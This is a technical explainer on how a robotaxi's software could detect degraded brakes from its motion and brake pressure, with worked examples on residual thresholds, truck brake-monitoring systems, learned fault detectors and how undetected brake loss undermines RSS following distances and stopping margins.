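Outside developers of driving software depend on documents and the carmaker's answers to learn what a fault code means, while a carmaker's own software engineers can ask colleagues. Toyota's 2019 draft refers developers to separate material for the fault codes, and the conditions for clearing a fault were still undecided. Toyota marked it as an early draft, and its partners may have had the missing material, so the gaps don't show what any working robotaxi lacks.

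Carmakers and their established suppliers can also misunderstand each other. JASPAR reports that agreeing on what interface signals mean takes longer as systems grow, and that differences between companies' specifications cause some of the confusion. JASPAR's standard signal names should help, but its specification excludes communication methods and safety concepts, so each project has to settle matters such as timeouts and checksums itself.

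Names can also be misleading. In Toyota's draft, the turn-signal status is "on" when the vehicle detects a disconnected lamp. The horn status stays "on" throughout a requested pattern, including the silent gaps, and the platform cannot detect a horn failure. In the 2023 edition, the wheel-speed pulse count keeps updating even if the sensor has failed. A developer who assumed a changing count meant the sensor was working could feed bad data into the car's estimate of its speed.

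A signal designed for a dashboard lamp may not distinguish between low fluid, an applied parking brake and a failed circuit, because the driver only needs a prompt to stop and investigate. A planner should respond differently to each. A lamp can also stay lit after its cause has gone, as Toyota's stability-control light could after the sequence described above. A proposed US rule also deals with warning lamps, but a developer needs the separate signals behind them.

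### A layered design for monitoring

Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, proposed a way to organise these checks across the whole car. "Fail-operational" means that the system continues its specified function after a fault. The design has three monitoring layers:

- The sensor and function monitor runs beside the driving functions and checks, for example, whether messages arrive on time and contain plausible values.
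- The controller safety mechanism checks each main computer chip and its basic software.
- The vehicle safety mechanism runs on a separate safety computer and checks the brakes, steering, data networks and power supply.

The brakes report their health to the vehicle safety mechanism, which must be the most reliable of the three. It has its own sensors and a second network, so it can stop the car if the main computer fails. It can also cut power to that computer to keep it from sending bad commands.

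The two lower layers may fail in arbitrary ways, so the vehicle safety mechanism and the controller safety mechanism also check each other by exchanging questions that require a correct calculation to answer. This catches some faults that a heartbeat misses, because a program can send regular heartbeats while its memory or processor is damaged.

Fu and colleagues traced a case with three faults. A sensor fails, and then the monitor that detected the failure also fails before reporting it. The controller safety mechanism detects the broken monitor, shuts down the affected software and passes on a report, and the vehicle safety mechanism begins a gentle stop. When the vehicle safety mechanism also fails, the controller safety mechanism detects the missing responses and commands an emergency stop.

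For brakes, the design uses heartbeats and a watchdog to detect a missing status message. To prevent wrong status readings, the paper suggests a "high-integrity sensor design", meaning a sensor built to be very unlikely to give a wrong reading. The design also defines five operating modes, from normal driving to an emergency stop, but the paper ties the changes between them to faults in the sensors, computers and networks. The stopping modes need working brakes, so the design would need a separate response to weak brakes.

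The researchers checked the logic with a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a model. After more than 10 days, it found a deadlock in an early version, in which diagnostic messages about a failed sensor filled the main network and blocked the command to send the car for repair. The model had passed every test when the network could hold one or two waiting messages, but failed when it could hold three. The team fixed the problem by letting the controller safety mechanism keep receiving diagnostics while its own command waited. The final model had over 1 billion states and met all five safety requirements.

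To keep the model manageable, Fu and colleagues assumed that every fault is permanent and always detected, and that the power supply never fails. The results therefore apply only after a check has detected the fault. If the pads have faded and the brake controller still reports "normal", nothing triggers the logic to leave its normal driving mode.

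## Whether the driving software can notice a brake fault from the car's motion

If the pads have faded and the brake controller still reports "normal", the driving software's only other evidence is how the car moves when it brakes. The software can compare the braking it commanded with the slowing its sensors measure. A large gap can reveal a lost brake circuit early in the next firm stop. Small losses are much harder to detect, and some serious ones don't show in the car's motion during ordinary driving.

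### Predicting the deceleration

The software first needs a prediction of how hard a healthy car would slow. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on automatic emergency braking, describes a braking car with three terms, for the brakes, air resistance and the slope of the road. Written as a deceleration, the balance is

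d = F/m + c × v²/m + g × s

F is the force the brakes should produce, m the car's mass, v its speed, c a constant that depends on the car's shape, g gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and s the slope, positive uphill. If a 2,200-kilogram car brakes with 4,400 newtons on a level road, the brakes contribute 2 metres per second squared of deceleration. Air resistance adds about 0.14 at 100 km/h and 0.03 at 50 km/h. Rolling resistance in the tyres adds roughly another 0.1, which the software can treat as constant.

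The value of F comes from measurements on a healthy car. *Longitudinal Dynamics Model Identification of an Electric Car* (2020) reports tests in which an electric car braked from about 125 km/h to a stop under a constant brake signal, with a different signal in each test. The researchers used the recordings to build curves of braking force against speed and brake signal. Even with the signal at zero, the car had some braking force from regeneration. A prediction that left this out would make weak friction brakes look healthier than they are.

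The residual is then the predicted deceleration minus the measured one:

r = d(predicted) − d(measured)

A positive value means the car is slowing less than it should, but it doesn't identify the cause. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) uses a similar residual for vehicle control and treats it as a mixture of sensor noise and model errors, such as a change in road friction that the model leaves out. The software has to rule out these other explanations before it can attribute the weak braking to a brake fault.

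### How a 20 per cent loss can hide in an ordinary stop

If the software assumes an empty car on a level road, it applies 4,400 newtons of braking force to slow the 2,200-kilogram car at 2 metres per second squared in a routine stop. With four passengers and luggage adding 300 kilograms, the same force slows the car at 1.76 metres per second squared. A 2 per cent downhill slope, which a passenger would hardly notice, takes off another 0.2. The table leaves out air and rolling resistance, which are the same in every row.

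| Condition of the car and road | Measured deceleration (m/s²) | Residual (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy brakes, empty, level | 2.00 | 0 |
| Healthy brakes, 300 kg load, level | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Healthy brakes, 300 kg load, 2% downhill | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| 20% of braking force lost, empty, level | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 20% of braking force lost, empty, 2% uphill | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The healthy car full of passengers looks worse than the empty car with a fault. A threshold of 0.3 would raise a false alarm for the full car on the downhill and miss the fault on the uphill. No other threshold separates the healthy rows from the faulty ones, so the software needs better estimates of mass and slope.

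The software can estimate the car's mass when the car pulls away. An electric motor's current gives a good indication of its torque, so if 4,400 newtons of drive force on a level road accelerate the car at 1.76 metres per second squared, the car weighs 2,500 kilograms. The software must not estimate the mass from braking, because a 2,200-kilogram car that has lost 20 per cent of its braking force slows exactly like a healthy one that weighs 2,750 kilograms. The software would mistake the fault for extra luggage.

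The software can estimate the road's slope by comparing the accelerometer with the wheel speeds. An accelerometer does not register gravity's pull along the road, because gravity acts equally on the sensor's case and on the small mass inside it. If the brakes supply 2 metres per second squared on a 2 per cent downhill, the wheel speeds show the car slowing at 1.8, but the accelerometer reads 2. The difference of 0.2 comes from the slope. Braking also makes the car's nose dip, and each degree of dip adds about 0.17 to the reading. In the simulated emergency stops of *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, the change in pitch differed clearly between types of vehicle, so engineers would have to calibrate the correction for dip for each model of car.

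If these methods estimate the mass to within 50 kilograms and the slope to within half a per cent, the two errors come to roughly 0.04 and 0.05 metres per second squared, or 0.09 together. A threshold of 0.25 leaves room for sensor noise and the nose dip, and the 20 per cent loss, at 0.4, is now well above it. Harder stops also help, because at 4 metres per second squared the same fault produces a residual of 0.8, while the slope error stays at 0.05.

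### Threshold and persistence time

Bumps, gusts and sensor noise push individual readings past any useful threshold, so the software also needs a persistence time, the period for which the residual must stay above the threshold before the software treats it as a fault. With a persistence time of half a second, a pothole causes no alarm, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres before the software reacts.

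Brakes also take time to build force. If they need 0.2 seconds and the prediction assumes an instant response, every stop begins with a residual of up to 2 metres per second squared. The software can model the delay, or it can ignore the first moments of each stop and detect a fault that much later in an emergency.

One threshold rarely suits every fault. A total loss of braking produces such a large residual that a tenth of a second may be enough to confirm it, while a 15 per cent loss takes longer. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an autonomous racing car that uses residuals to check its sensors, though not its brakes, with a lower threshold for degradation and a higher one for critical errors. The car has two independent sources of absolute position and avoids an emergency response when only one of them looks wrong. A brake monitor could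 similarly require both the wheel speeds and the accelerometer to indicate a fault before it triggers a hard stop, since a false alarm on a motorway is dangerous.

### Finding the faulty wheel

Wheel speeds give some idea of which brake has failed, whereas deceleration is measured for the car as a whole. Braking makes a tyre slip slightly. In a gentle stop the slip may be about 1 per cent, or 0.14 metres per second at 50 km/h. A wheel whose brake has failed keeps turning at road speed, so its sensor reads a little higher than the others.

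A tyre that has lost 5 millimetres of tread on a 350-millimetre radius turns 1.4 per cent faster than a new one, which is more than the difference that would indicate a brake fault. The software can correct for this by learning each wheel's normal ratio while the car cruises. It also has to allow for bends, where the outer wheels travel further.

Weak brakes and a slippery road both make the car slow less than predicted, but wheel speeds also help distinguish them. On ice, the wheels slip much more than usual for the commanded force, and anti-lock braking may start, whereas with weak brakes they slip less than usual. Light braking on a slippery road may cause neither extra slip nor anti-lock braking, because the tyres still have enough grip.

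The car's rotation, or yaw, can reveal uneven braking between left and right. If one front brake fails, the car pulls towards the working one. The steering controller will probably correct this before the car visibly swings, so the software should check the steering angle needed to brake in a straight line. A road that tilts sideways also requires steering correction, but it does so whether or not the car is braking.

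Some cars can compare their brakes directly. *Heuristic Multi-Corner Performance Monitoring of Brake Actuator Output* (2026), a US patent application, covers brake systems with a separate actuator at each wheel. The controller divides each actuator's measured output by its commanded output, weights the result according to speed and steering angle, and reports a fault when the difference between wheels exceeds a set percentage. If three brakes deliver 98 per cent of their command and the fourth delivers 78, the controller can see the difference without estimating the car's mass or the road's slope. The comparison fails when all the brakes weaken together, for example when a long descent overheats them evenly. It also misses a single faded pad if the sensors measure clamping force, because the motor still presses the pad as hard as before.

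### Braking capacity that the car never uses

The checks described so far work only while the car is braking. If a hose bursts while the car is cruising, the predicted and measured braking forces are both zero, so the residual stays at zero until the car next brakes. A car on an empty motorway may go half an hour without braking.

Some faults also go undetected in gentle braking. If a fault reduces the force produced by every command, careful measurement during gentle stops shows how it would affect a hard one. Pads with 20 per cent less friction, for example, lose 20 per cent of their force at both 10 bar and 80 bar. Other faults lower the maximum force without changing the response below it. Suppose a worn booster motor can build no more than 40 bar. The 2,200-kilogram car needs about 18 bar for a routine stop at 2 metres per second squared and about 80 bar for an emergency stop at 9, so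 it has lost half its maximum braking. In routine stops the pressure is still correct and the residual is zero, and the software may not command more than 40 bar until an emergency.

A car whose maximum braking has dropped produces the same data as a healthy car until it tries to brake harder than the reduced maximum, so even a better algorithm can't detect the fault from gentler stops. The data can only show that the brakes worked up to the hardest level recently used. If the hardest stop this week reached 3.5 metres per second squared, that is the best-supported figure for the car's available deceleration, and any higher figure is an assumption based on the design and earlier tests.

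### When the controller hides the loss

The motion controller described earlier requests more braking when the car slows too little. This helps the passengers in that stop but makes a brake fault harder to detect from the car's motion. Brake systems can also make this correction internally. *Electronic Braking Performance Monitoring Systems*, a page from the trailer-leasing company TIP Group, describes how a truck's electronic brakes measure the deceleration and keep adjusting the demands to truck and trailer until it matches the target.

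The next table shows the 2,200-kilogram car as its brake pads gradually lose friction and the controller compensates. The table assumes a maximum brake pressure of 100 bar and tyres that allow a deceleration of up to 9 metres per second squared.

| Friction between pad and disc | Pressure for a 2 m/s² stop | Pressure per m/s² | Hardest possible stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (healthy) | 17.6 bar | 8.8 bar | 9 m/s² (tyre limit) |
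| 0.3 | 23.5 bar | 11.7 bar | 8.5 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 35.2 bar | 17.6 bar | 5.7 m/s² |

The car slows at exactly 2 metres per second squared in every row. If the software compares the measured deceleration with the deceleration it requested, the residual is zero, even when the car has lost more than a third of its emergency braking. The fault is obvious if the software instead predicts the deceleration from the pressure the brakes used. In the middle row, 23.5 bar should slow a healthy car at 2.7 metres per second squared, but this car slows at only 2.

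The remedy is to record how much brake pressure the car needs per unit of deceleration and compare that ratio from one stop to the next. This works only if the brake controller reports the pressure or something derived from it. The torque estimate in JASPAR's interface would be enough, even though it may be calculated from an assumed pad friction, because the software would compare it with the car's motion. If the controller reports only a status flag and the braking request it was sent, the software can't make this comparison.

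Regenerative braking can hide a loss in the same way. If the drive motors provide nearly all the force in ordinary stops, the friction brakes may be weak for months without affecting the residual. A useful record must subtract the motors' share of the force and count only stops in which the friction brakes supplied a substantial part of it.

*Real-time Fault Estimation for a Class of Discrete-Time Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2021), which estimates steering faults, argues that an automated car should not compensate for a fault in closed loop without knowing its size, because a large fault should send the car to a safe state instead. In the paper's example, a filter designed for one speed reacted when the fault grew, but its output did not settle at the fault's true size as the car's speed varied. A filter that took the speed into account found the size exactly in a simulation without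 measurement noise. For brakes, the equivalent mistake would be a monitor that reports a 10 per cent loss of braking when the true loss is 30 per cent.

### What trucks already do

Truck operators have the most practical experience with this kind of monitoring. In *A Review of Brake Performance Monitoring Systems*, written for the UK Department for Transport, McCarthy, Edwards and colleagues (2025) found nine such systems on the market for trailers and one built into DAF trucks. The DAF system calculates the expected deceleration, allowing for the retarder (an extra slowing device that spares the friction brakes), and warns the driver if the actual deceleration is lower. Overheated brakes or worn discs can trigger the warning.

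The trailer systems work more slowly and more carefully:

1. Record the demanded pressure and the change in speed for each braking event.
2. Discard events that would mislead, such as those with anti-lock braking active, a very low pressure or a rapidly changing pedal.
3. Correct for the slope, or discard events on steep roads.
4. Fit a line through the remaining events and extend it to 650 kilopascals (6.5 bar), the highest control-line pressure that UN Regulation No. 13, an international rule on brakes, allows in a trailer's braking test.

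The British Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's specification, *Electronic braking performance monitoring system (EBPMS)*, requires results to have a 95 per cent confidence interval and a margin of error below 3 per cent. EBPMS products need between about 100 and 1,000 braking events to achieve this, which usually takes at least a few days. Averaging reduces the error because passengers, slopes and wind vary from stop to stop while a fault remains. If each stop has a random error of 0.2 metres per second squared, the average of 100 stops has an error of about 0.02.

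A city robotaxi that brakes 30 times an hour would collect 100 events in a little over three hours, so the method could catch fading friction or wear from dragging brakes within a shift, but it is far too slow to catch a burst hose. Some trailer systems give an early warning after a short series of low values, before the result is statistically valid, which is a sensible compromise.

The final step, extending a line from gentle stops to 650 kilopascals, assumes that the brakes will keep responding in proportion to pressure. A trailer with a fault that lowers only its maximum braking would break that assumption and could still pass.

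Low overall braking is also only one kind of defect. McCarthy and colleagues studied annual inspections of British commercial vehicles that found brake defects. Low braking efficiency, the only defect that current monitors measure directly, appeared in 45 per cent of these inspections for trailers, 20 per cent for heavy goods vehicles and 4 per cent for buses and coaches. The other inspections found problems such as brakes that bind or pull unevenly, or defects in the parking brake. Nobody independently checks that the monitors work. All the suppliers said that their products had detected weak brakes that a roller test then confirmed, but only a few had also tested them on a track with the brakes on one axle disabled.

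### Testing the brakes on purpose

A driverless car can test its brakes to get evidence that routine driving doesn't provide. The simplest test is one hard stop in an empty depot. Stopping from 30 km/h at 6 metres per second squared takes about 6 metres and shows that the whole system, from command to tyre, can brake that hard, at least at that brake temperature. A stationary car could also apply its brakes and push against them with the drive motor. If they hold against 5,000 newtons, they can decelerate the 2,200-kilogram car at 2.3 metres per second squared or more. This second test would find very weak pads but give little information about emergency braking.

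McCarthy and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle could test itself by braking one axle or wheel at a time, which would locate a weak brake in a way ordinary monitoring cannot. They add that someone would first have to show that this is safe on public roads. They approached developers of automated vehicles, but none took part, so the review gives no evidence of how robotaxi companies test their brakes today.

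Regular firm use also keeps the brakes working. McCarthy and colleagues describe "sleeping brakes", whose pads have run too cool for too long and lost friction without wearing out. Hard braking can restore the friction if somebody notices early enough. Regenerative braking is likely to make the problem more common. One countermeasure is to brake a single axle firmly instead of every axle lightly.

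Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Braking Force Distribution Strategy for Brake-by-Wire Systems*, proposed using the rear brakes much less in normal driving, so that they last longer and are available as a backup if the front brakes fail. In simulations and tests on a real vehicle, rear-brake use fell sharply with no loss of braking performance. However, using the rear brakes less also leaves fewer chances to notice a hidden fault in them.

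Exercising the backup has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a perfect test every 20 hours left about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the backup was broken at any moment. If the car used the backup for one routine stop every hour, and a routine stop could reveal every fault, the chance would fall to about 1 in 200,000. Routine stops can't reveal every fault, so the car would still need an occasional hard test. The wear from a few gentle stops a day is probably acceptable.

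### How well the published detectors work

Researchers have built fault detectors for brake systems for more than two decades. Straky, Muenchhof and Isermann (2002) modelled the fluid in a car's brakes to find leaks and trapped air early, using only sensors that modern cars already had. Chen, Ng and colleagues (2004), in *Testing and Evaluation of Robust Fault Detection and Identification*, used the car's motion as well as its brakes, which is closer to what driving software would do.

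The researchers' test car was a Buick LeSabre on a track in California. A set of filters took in the throttle and brake commands and the sensor readings, and each filter produced a signal, called a residual, meant to respond to one kind of fault. When the researchers introduced an error of 200 psi (about 14 bar) in the brake actuator, the actuator's residual rose and the residual for the rear wheel-speed sensor stayed small. They also created a "real" brake fault by having the driver press the pedal at 24 metres per second while the system was not commanding braking. The brake residual rose clearly and fell again when the driver released the pedal.

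That shows the method can detect braking nobody asked for. This is easier than detecting missing braking, because unrequested braking changes the car's speed when it should be steady. The filters also worked only in third gear, and some performed badly when the throttle was nearly closed, as it is when a car starts to brake. Opening the throttle with no fault present raised the wheel-speed residuals to as much as 0.45 on a scale where 1 represented the fault, so a threshold of 0.4 would have given a false alarm.

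Newer detectors learn from data instead of using a hand-built model of the car. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Automotive Systems Using SAAD* (2024) trained one on "underbrake" cases, in which the car brakes too little, using a test bench that connected a real electronic control unit to a simulated vehicle. The training set had 150 manoeuvres at speeds up to 150 km/h and pedal pressures from 5 to 100 per cent. The wide range helps because it includes the hard braking that ordinary driving lacks. The bench doesn't reproduce passengers getting in and out or rain on a worn road, the conditions most likely to cause false alarms.

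Robotics researchers have gone further with learned estimates of an actuator's health. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives each joint a health value between 0 and 1, where 0.7 means the joint carries out only 70 per cent of a command. A network learns to estimate this value from recent commands and movements in simulation, where the true value is known, and the robot's controller uses the estimate on deployment. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a similar network for walking robots and gives it a series of recent measurements, because a single one cannot always reveal an actuator failure.

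The same approach could estimate a brake's health from the last few stops. A health value that scales every command equally describes faded pads well, but it cannot represent a brake that works normally up to 40 bar but cannot exceed that pressure. Engineers would have to include that fault in the training simulations, and even then the network could not detect it until the car braked hard.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) describes another difficulty with learned estimators, which is that an earlier method mixed together the effects of an actuator fault and of unmodelled dynamics. In a car, such a method could confuse a weak brake with a heavy trailer. The paper's own design trains networks in advance to estimate actuator and sensor faults, then adjusts only their last layers during operation, aiming to keep different faults distinguishable.

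Detection rates mean little without the size of the fault and how much the machine was moving. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026), a study of a simulated robot joint, reports results separately for each level of severity and four ranges of joint speed. One method scored between about 97 and 99 per cent throughout, while others varied. For the smallest losses of joint force, the paper's own method identified the fault type better than two alternatives in all four speed ranges, but on average it also raised more false alarms than either. A brake study could similarly report results by the size of the braking loss and how hard the car braked. Published results for road cars that combine detection rate, delay and false alarms are hard to find, so nobody outside the companies can say how small a brake fault a robotaxi would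 detect.

### From a detected fault to a decision

A residual becomes useful when other software can act on it. Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving*, set out an architecture with three parts. A nominal channel drives the car when all is well, a health monitor checks the vehicle continuously, and a safety channel takes over after a severe fault. The monitor's work proceeds in steps:

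1. Detection establishes that there is a fault.
2. Isolation finds where it is.
3. Identification determines its type and size.
4. Severity classification decides whether the car can carry on, continue with reduced function, or must stop.

The paper does not cover how to design the monitor. Its simulations assume that the fault has already been detected and that its size is known and constant. As evidence that a monitor is feasible, the paper cites the same researchers' earlier work on fault estimators. An early version of that work, *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020), demonstrates the method on steering control.

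They then simulated a power-steering failure that halved the steering response and, separately, a halving of the rear tyres' cornering stiffness. Compared with a controller that ignored the change, one that accounted for it reduced the largest sideways error by up to 33 per cent for the steering failure and by 92 per cent for the tyres. They did not simulate a brake failure, but the benefit should carry over, since a planner that accounts for a braking limit of 4 metres per second squared will brake earlier. Both reductions depend on a perfect diagnosis, and brake faults are hard to diagnose because their size is uncertain.

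In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) present a model that predicts, with a statistical guarantee, whether a car with healthy, degraded or failed actuators can still follow a planned path closely enough. An overall guarantee can mislead when faults are rare. If 95 per cent of the data comes from healthy cars and the prediction holds for 92 per cent of those, it can hold for only 52 per cent of the faulty ones and still reach 90 per cent overall. Reuter and colleagues therefore used methods that aim for the same guarantee in each group. The model only covers sideways deviation from the path, so predicting stopping distance would need a separate model.

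### Driving models that learn everything at once

Many newer systems replace separate perception and planning programs with one end-to-end model, a neural network that turns camera images into a path or driving commands. Such a model might learn to brake harder when the car responds weakly, but only if its inputs include its own recent commands and the car's response. Its training data would also have to include driving with weak brakes. Fleet recordings would contain few examples of this, because operators repair cars with known brake faults.

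Published tests of end-to-end models with degraded brakes are hard to find. *FaultGene* (2026) comes close, but its faults affect sensors and computing rather than brakes. It generates fault tests for a modular driving system and for PilotNet, an end-to-end network designed mainly for lane-keeping. In the modular system, random bit errors in the control software did more damage than errors in perception or planning because they go straight into the commands to the car. In a brake fault, by contrast, the command is correct but the car doesn't carry it out properly.

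*TerraTransfer* (2026) trains a driving policy in simulation on cars whose response varies at random. Four coefficients, including those for throttle and acceleration, range from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The policy receives these coefficients as input, so it learns to drive a sluggish car without having to detect the sluggishness itself. A real car has no sensor that provides such a coefficient for its brakes.

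It would not be difficult to test whether a model can detect weak brakes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) measured how its models brake by experiment, because an end-to-end model has no separate braking function to inspect. The researchers placed an obstacle ahead of the simulated car and moved it further away until the car stopped without a collision. Repeating the test with 20 or 50 per cent of the braking force removed would show whether a model adapts. A model that brakes at the same point as before will need a longer distance to stop and may hit the obstacle, while one that has learned to detect the weak response might brake earlier at the next obstacle.

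Developers can run a residual monitor beside an end-to-end model instead of waiting for the model to learn to notice brake faults. The monitor needs only the brake pressure and the car's motion, regardless of which program decided to brake. The model could then take the monitor's estimate as an input, like the one that *TerraTransfer* gives its policy.

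## Why an undetected fault can make a safe stop impossible

The planner sets the car's speed and following distance using an assumed braking deceleration. If a fault has reduced the deceleration the brakes can deliver and the planner still uses the old figure, the car may already be going too fast or following too closely to stop safely when it first has to brake hard, even with full braking.

### One stop, with and without the knowledge

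Suppose a driverless car rounds a bend at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) on a dry street and a parked van blocks the lane. The planner expects a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Leaving out the reaction time, the stopping distance is

13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres

The planner chose 50 km/h because the car could see far enough round the bend to stop from that speed. But a fault has halved the available deceleration to 3.5 m/s², so the car needs 27.6 metres to stop instead of 13.8. At the planned stopping point, it is still doing about 35 km/h. Half the braking force removes only half the car's kinetic energy over the same distance, and because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the car has lost less than a third of its speed.

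If the driving software had detected the fault, the car could have taken the bend at 35 km/h and would then have stopped in 13.8 metres with the same damaged brakes. The table repeats the calculation for other losses.

| Braking lost | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Speed after 13.8 metres | Speed from which the car can stop in 13.8 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.8 m | 0 | 50 km/h |
| 10% | 15.3 m | 16 km/h | 47 km/h |
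| 20% | 17.2 m | 22 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 50% | 27.6 m | 35 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 75% | 55.1 m | 43 km/h | 25 km/h |

Even a 20 per cent loss of braking, which a full load and a gentle slope can hide in routine stops, leaves the car moving at 22 km/h where it should have stopped. Driving 5 km/h slower would have been enough to prevent this. A planner can also allow for small undetected losses by keeping a margin. Adding a quarter to the calculated stopping distance exactly covers a 20 per cent loss, but a 50 per cent loss doubles the distance needed.

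### Following another car

The best-known formula for a safe following distance comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In slightly simpler symbols than theirs, the minimum gap is

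d = v₁ρ + ½Aρ² + (v₁ + ρA)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

- d is the distance from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- v₁ is the speed of the following car, and v₂ the speed of the car ahead.
- ρ is the response time, before the following car begins to brake.
- A is the hardest the following car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least deceleration with which the following car then brakes to a stop.
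- B is the greatest deceleration the car ahead might use.

The formula describes a worst case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it reacts, the third gives its stopping distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the stopping distance of the car ahead.

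For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and A, b and B at 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap should be 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. If the following car can actually brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the third term doubles and the gap should be about 59 metres.

A car that keeps a 22-metre gap with those weak brakes hits the car ahead at about 53 km/h, just after that car has stopped. That gap would be safe only if both cars were travelling at about 39 km/h or less. The required gap also grows faster as the brakes get weaker. A drop in b from 6 to 5 adds about 7 metres, while a drop from 3 to 2 adds about 37.

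Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car never hits the one ahead if it starts at a safe distance and follows their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules. Whenever the gap shrinks to the minimum safe distance, the car must, after its response time, brake at a set rate b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. No collision can happen during this period, so by induction none happens at all. But the proof assumes the car can brake at b whenever it needs to. The paper separates functional safety, which concerns hardware and software failures, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are sound when everything works, and RSS covers only nominal safety.

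That is reasonable, but it means that somebody else has to confirm that b is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, and they expected a higher b for a robotic car because it can brake more effectively than a typical human. A higher b shortens the gap and makes a hidden fault more dangerous. With b at 8, the two cars in the example need only about 13 metres between them, and a car whose brakes had dropped to 3 would be 46 metres too close instead of 37.

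Later models still set the braking limit in advance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) lists it as a vehicle-specific parameter. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a model based on UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule on automated lane keeping. It sets the braking limit at 6 metres per second squared for the car under test and 7 for the other car, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds.

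*VLM-CASE* (2026) sets the car's assumed deceleration to the smaller of the tyre limit for the reported surface and the mechanical limit of the brakes. The tyre limit falls with the road's grip, but nothing in the formula lowers the mechanical limit after a fault. On ice this may not matter. If the tyres allow 2 metres per second squared and the weakened brakes can still reach 4 using all the wheels, the estimate of 2 is correct. The formula overestimates braking on a dry road, where the planner uses the highest speeds and shortest gaps.

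### What if the car simply assumed weak brakes?

A planner could avoid the problem by always using a pessimistic figure for the car's braking ability. In research funded by Intel, where Weast worked, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) worked out the drawbacks of this in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They pointed out that braking ability is hard to know because, besides the fade, wear and water described earlier, it can be affected by actuator damage, cold or bald tyres, and interactions with anti-lock braking or stability control. A catastrophic brake failure during a panic stop breaks the assumptions on which the RSS guarantee depends.

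They then calculated the RSS distance for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a lead car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared).

| The following car can brake at no less than | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²) | 40.5 m |
| 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) | 52.4 m |
| 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g (1.0 m/s²) | 338.2 m |

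A car that always has to allow for braking at only 0.3 g would leave a gap of 100 metres on a busy motorway. Other drivers would pull into the gap, and the car would have to drop back again. Koopman and colleagues wanted automated cars to be useful as well as safe, and doubted that other road users would tolerate very large gaps on a warm summer day.

Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing driving conditions into many small regions, called micro operational design domains, each with its own bounds on braking. RSS can prove a distance safe within one region, but it is uncertain whether the car has picked the right region. They noted that the regions help only if the car can tell them apart, which might mean using the brakes occasionally to check that they haven't changed. They did not work out how often or how hard. A car that can't tell whether it will brake at 0.6 g or 0.3 g has to keep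 100 metres or accept that 40 metres might be too short.

They also found that the original formula is slightly wrong when the car ahead has the failing brakes, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. A following car with good brakes can hit the car ahead before they stop, even if it needs less distance to stop. In the earlier example at 20 metres per second, if the following car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the car ahead at only 3, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the cars need about 1.3 metres.

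### The time available to respond

Some faults occur without warning, leaving the car limited time to respond before it runs out of road. Engineers call this time the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) cites the definition in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car has to both detect the fault and react to it within this interval, as *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains.

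Suppose the car at 50 km/h is 40 metres from a stationary queue and about to brake when its main brake unit fails completely. The backup can slow the car at 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 27.6 metres. That leaves 12.4 metres, which the car covers in 0.9 seconds. Each tenth of a second costs 1.4 metres. One way to spend the time would be:

1. The planner requests braking, and the software waits 0.2 seconds, as long as healthy brakes take to respond.
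2. The car still isn't slowing, and the software confirms the fault after a persistence time of 0.1 seconds.
3. Sending the request to the backup takes another 0.1 seconds.
4. The backup needs 0.3 seconds to build force.

The total is 0.7 seconds, and the car stops almost 3 metres short of the queue. If the developers had set the persistence time to half a second to avoid false alarms, the total would be 1.1 seconds, and the car would hit the queue at about 16 km/h.

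A brake failure during an emergency stop leaves even less time. If the car is braking at 7 m/s² with a margin of 2 metres and loses half its braking as the stop begins, a backup has to restore full force within about 0.3 seconds. Because the car is still slowing, each tenth of a second of delay adds about 0.7 metres to the stopping distance, instead of the 1.4 metres it would add with no braking.

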